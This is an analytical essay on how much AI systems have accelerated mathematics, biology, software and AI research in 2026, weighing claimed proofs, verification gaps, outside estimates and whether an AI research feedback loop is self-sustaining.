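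Epoch AI tested AI systems, with a fixed budget, on 68 open Erdős problems in its FrontierMath project that it had not chosen for their answers. The systems solved 2, or about 3%. With so few problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. But it suggests that the systems Epoch AI tested would still probably fail to solve a typical open problem.

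The 722 manuscripts have been checked far less completely than the Riemann proof. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half were released without full verification. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, a minimum because it counts only errors found so far. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

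OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. It released its output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can be. The third is a claimed 1,147-page proof of part of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. OpenAI gave this proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, so it does not yet count as evidence.

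### Whether mathematics jumped or sped up

If Clay is right that the Navier–Stokes problem has "apparently been settled", two Millennium problems were solved within 73 days, after one in the previous 26 years. If solutions still arrived at random about once every 26 years, the chance of two or more in a given 73-day period would be about 1 in 30,000. This period was chosen after seeing the results, but even the chance of two solutions that close together at any time in 26 years would be under 1%. The old rate almost certainly no longer applied in the autumn of 2026.

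The new rate may not last, because OpenAI's October release could be a one-time jump in the number of solved problems. If the company gave the same 4,000 problems to the same model again, it would probably get few new solutions. OpenAI would need a better model, much more computing power or a new supply of problems to repeat the jump.

There are signs of improvement as well as a backlog. The Erdős claim of 2025 contained no new solutions, but the following August OpenAI had ten results, and by September it said it had resolved more than 100 open problems. These figures aren't a proper trend, because OpenAI chose the problems and decided what to count each time. Forecasters would have a curve they could extend if every new model attempted a standard set of open problems with the same budget. Someone outside the companies would have to choose the problems and replace the ones that were solved.

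The Navier–Stokes result also shows how much can depend on a decision to try. OpenAI began training the model in late August, and by 8 September a rumor had led it to spend millions of dollars on six problems. A forecaster who had tracked the model's test scores perfectly would not have known the company was about to do this. But the attempt left five of the six problems unsolved, so money and 10,000 agents weren't enough by themselves.

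### How much sooner the results came

A forecaster also wants to know how long these discoveries would have taken without AI. For Navier–Stokes, people seem to have been close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, said everyone agreed that it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year and released results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement.

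OpenAI's run may therefore have brought the answer forward by only a few months. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using AI systems from both companies, so their progress doesn't show what mathematicians could have done without AI. AI as a whole could have saved much more time than OpenAI's run did.

The two efforts probably weren't independent, so they aren't a good example of a multiple. OpenAI at least knew from the rumors that prompted its effort that a solution might be within reach. Buckmaster believes it also learned something about the pair's approach. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Later it said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system,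 even through training, but nobody outside the company can check this.

The Riemann hypothesis is a stronger case for AI having made a large difference, because no other team has a confirmed proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a paper claiming a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked entirely without AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people, with help from AI, have since found possible problems in Masullo's argument.

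Separating an AI system's contribution from what people already knew is even harder in biology. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, Claude may have contributed a useful final step, but the time it saved has to be measured from the point the group had reached. Faster thinking also can't easily replace four years of laboratory work.

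### Proofs that nobody understands yet

A proof speeds up later research mainly by giving people methods they can use elsewhere, and the new proofs have provided few so far. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own work, said OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the 722 manuscripts as AI garbage. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of those he read and found that they cited other people's work more carefully.

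The Riemann proof has some immediate value, because many published theorems that assume the hypothesis no longer depend on a guess. But hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians had hoped that a proof would explain why it holds. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". He still defended Alpöge for releasing the code, but Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

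In the idea production function, a proof like this adds a theorem to the stock of ideas but not yet many methods for producing the next one. Those methods may follow soon. Within five days of the announcement, researchers had begun to develop shorter versions of the Riemann proof. Alpöge, who admitted that his code "is full of garbage", expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. AI might also write explanations of new proofs. If it does not, understanding the proofs will become the slow step for people, however quickly AI produces them.

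AI could also slow other researchers down. In a comment that Willison quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a rumor alone can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a problem before the original researchers have fully developed their ideas. Researchers may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. Open sharing helps mathematicians build on each other's work quickly, so any loss of it would offset some of the gains from AI, though nobody has measured this effect yet.

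### The pace inside AI companies

A speed-up would matter most in AI research itself. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure isn't independent.

That same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports its tests of the model, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be smaller, since people have to supervise Claude, or larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. This calculation also assumes that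 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time, which may not be true.

The main evidence for a larger effect is METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR is an outside organization, which makes its estimate more credible than a company's rating of itself. The two documents are two months apart, which may explain some of the difference, and they may also define the pace of progress differently.

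Other evidence suggests that AI helps much more with some parts of research than with others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

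Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own, but this was an independent test. In mathematics, a Lean checker can reject thousands of bad proofs with almost no effort, so a model can be wrong most of the time and still succeed. No such program can decide whether an experiment in AI was worth running or whether its results support the conclusion. People have to judge both, and their workload grows as the agents produce more.

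The technology writer Ramez Naam was similarly skeptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He read OpenAI's own charts as showing flat results on real research tasks, even though its models were improving quickly on many other tests. OpenAI chose and scored the research tasks, so his reading has the same weakness as the figures that suggest a speed-up.

### More code, fewer extra products

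Software offers a broader test because outsiders can count what programmers produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan account.

The gap is about what we would expect if writing code is only part of making a product. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. Releases would rise by 30% if the other work, such as testing and deciding what to build, originally took about 64% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the 2.8 comes from the highest estimate, a 180% increase in activity, and more activity isn't the same as more speed. Some of the extra code may also have little value.

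In research, as in software, measuring the effect of AI by the number of lines written, experiments run or manuscripts posted would probably overestimate it. The number of released products is a better measure, and the number that people use is better still, but both take longer to change. A small effect on downloads in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the eventual effect of the tools that programmers started using that year.

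### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A faster pace in AI research could be the start of a process that keeps accelerating, or a single gain that soon levels off. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop is below the self-sustaining threshold, but they relied on developers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too high or too low.

Even if METR's estimate that the pace of progress has about doubled is accurate, it doesn't show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. A loop with half the strength it needs eventually doubles the pace, which then stays there. A loop that is exactly strong enough doubles the pace after its first round of feedback, then raises it to three and four times the original. The estimate therefore fits both a process that has nearly finished and one that has barely begun. The doubling could also have come from hiring more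 people and buying more chips, with hardly any feedback.

Forecasters could tell these cases apart by measuring the pace several times, a few months apart, and tracking staff and computing power over the same period. If the pace levels off while staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates, the loop is weak. If the pace keeps rising faster than that growth can explain, the loop is probably sustaining itself or close to it. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, more than 20 researchers reported in September 2026 that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If those extrapolations are about right, there would be time for only a few such measurements before then.
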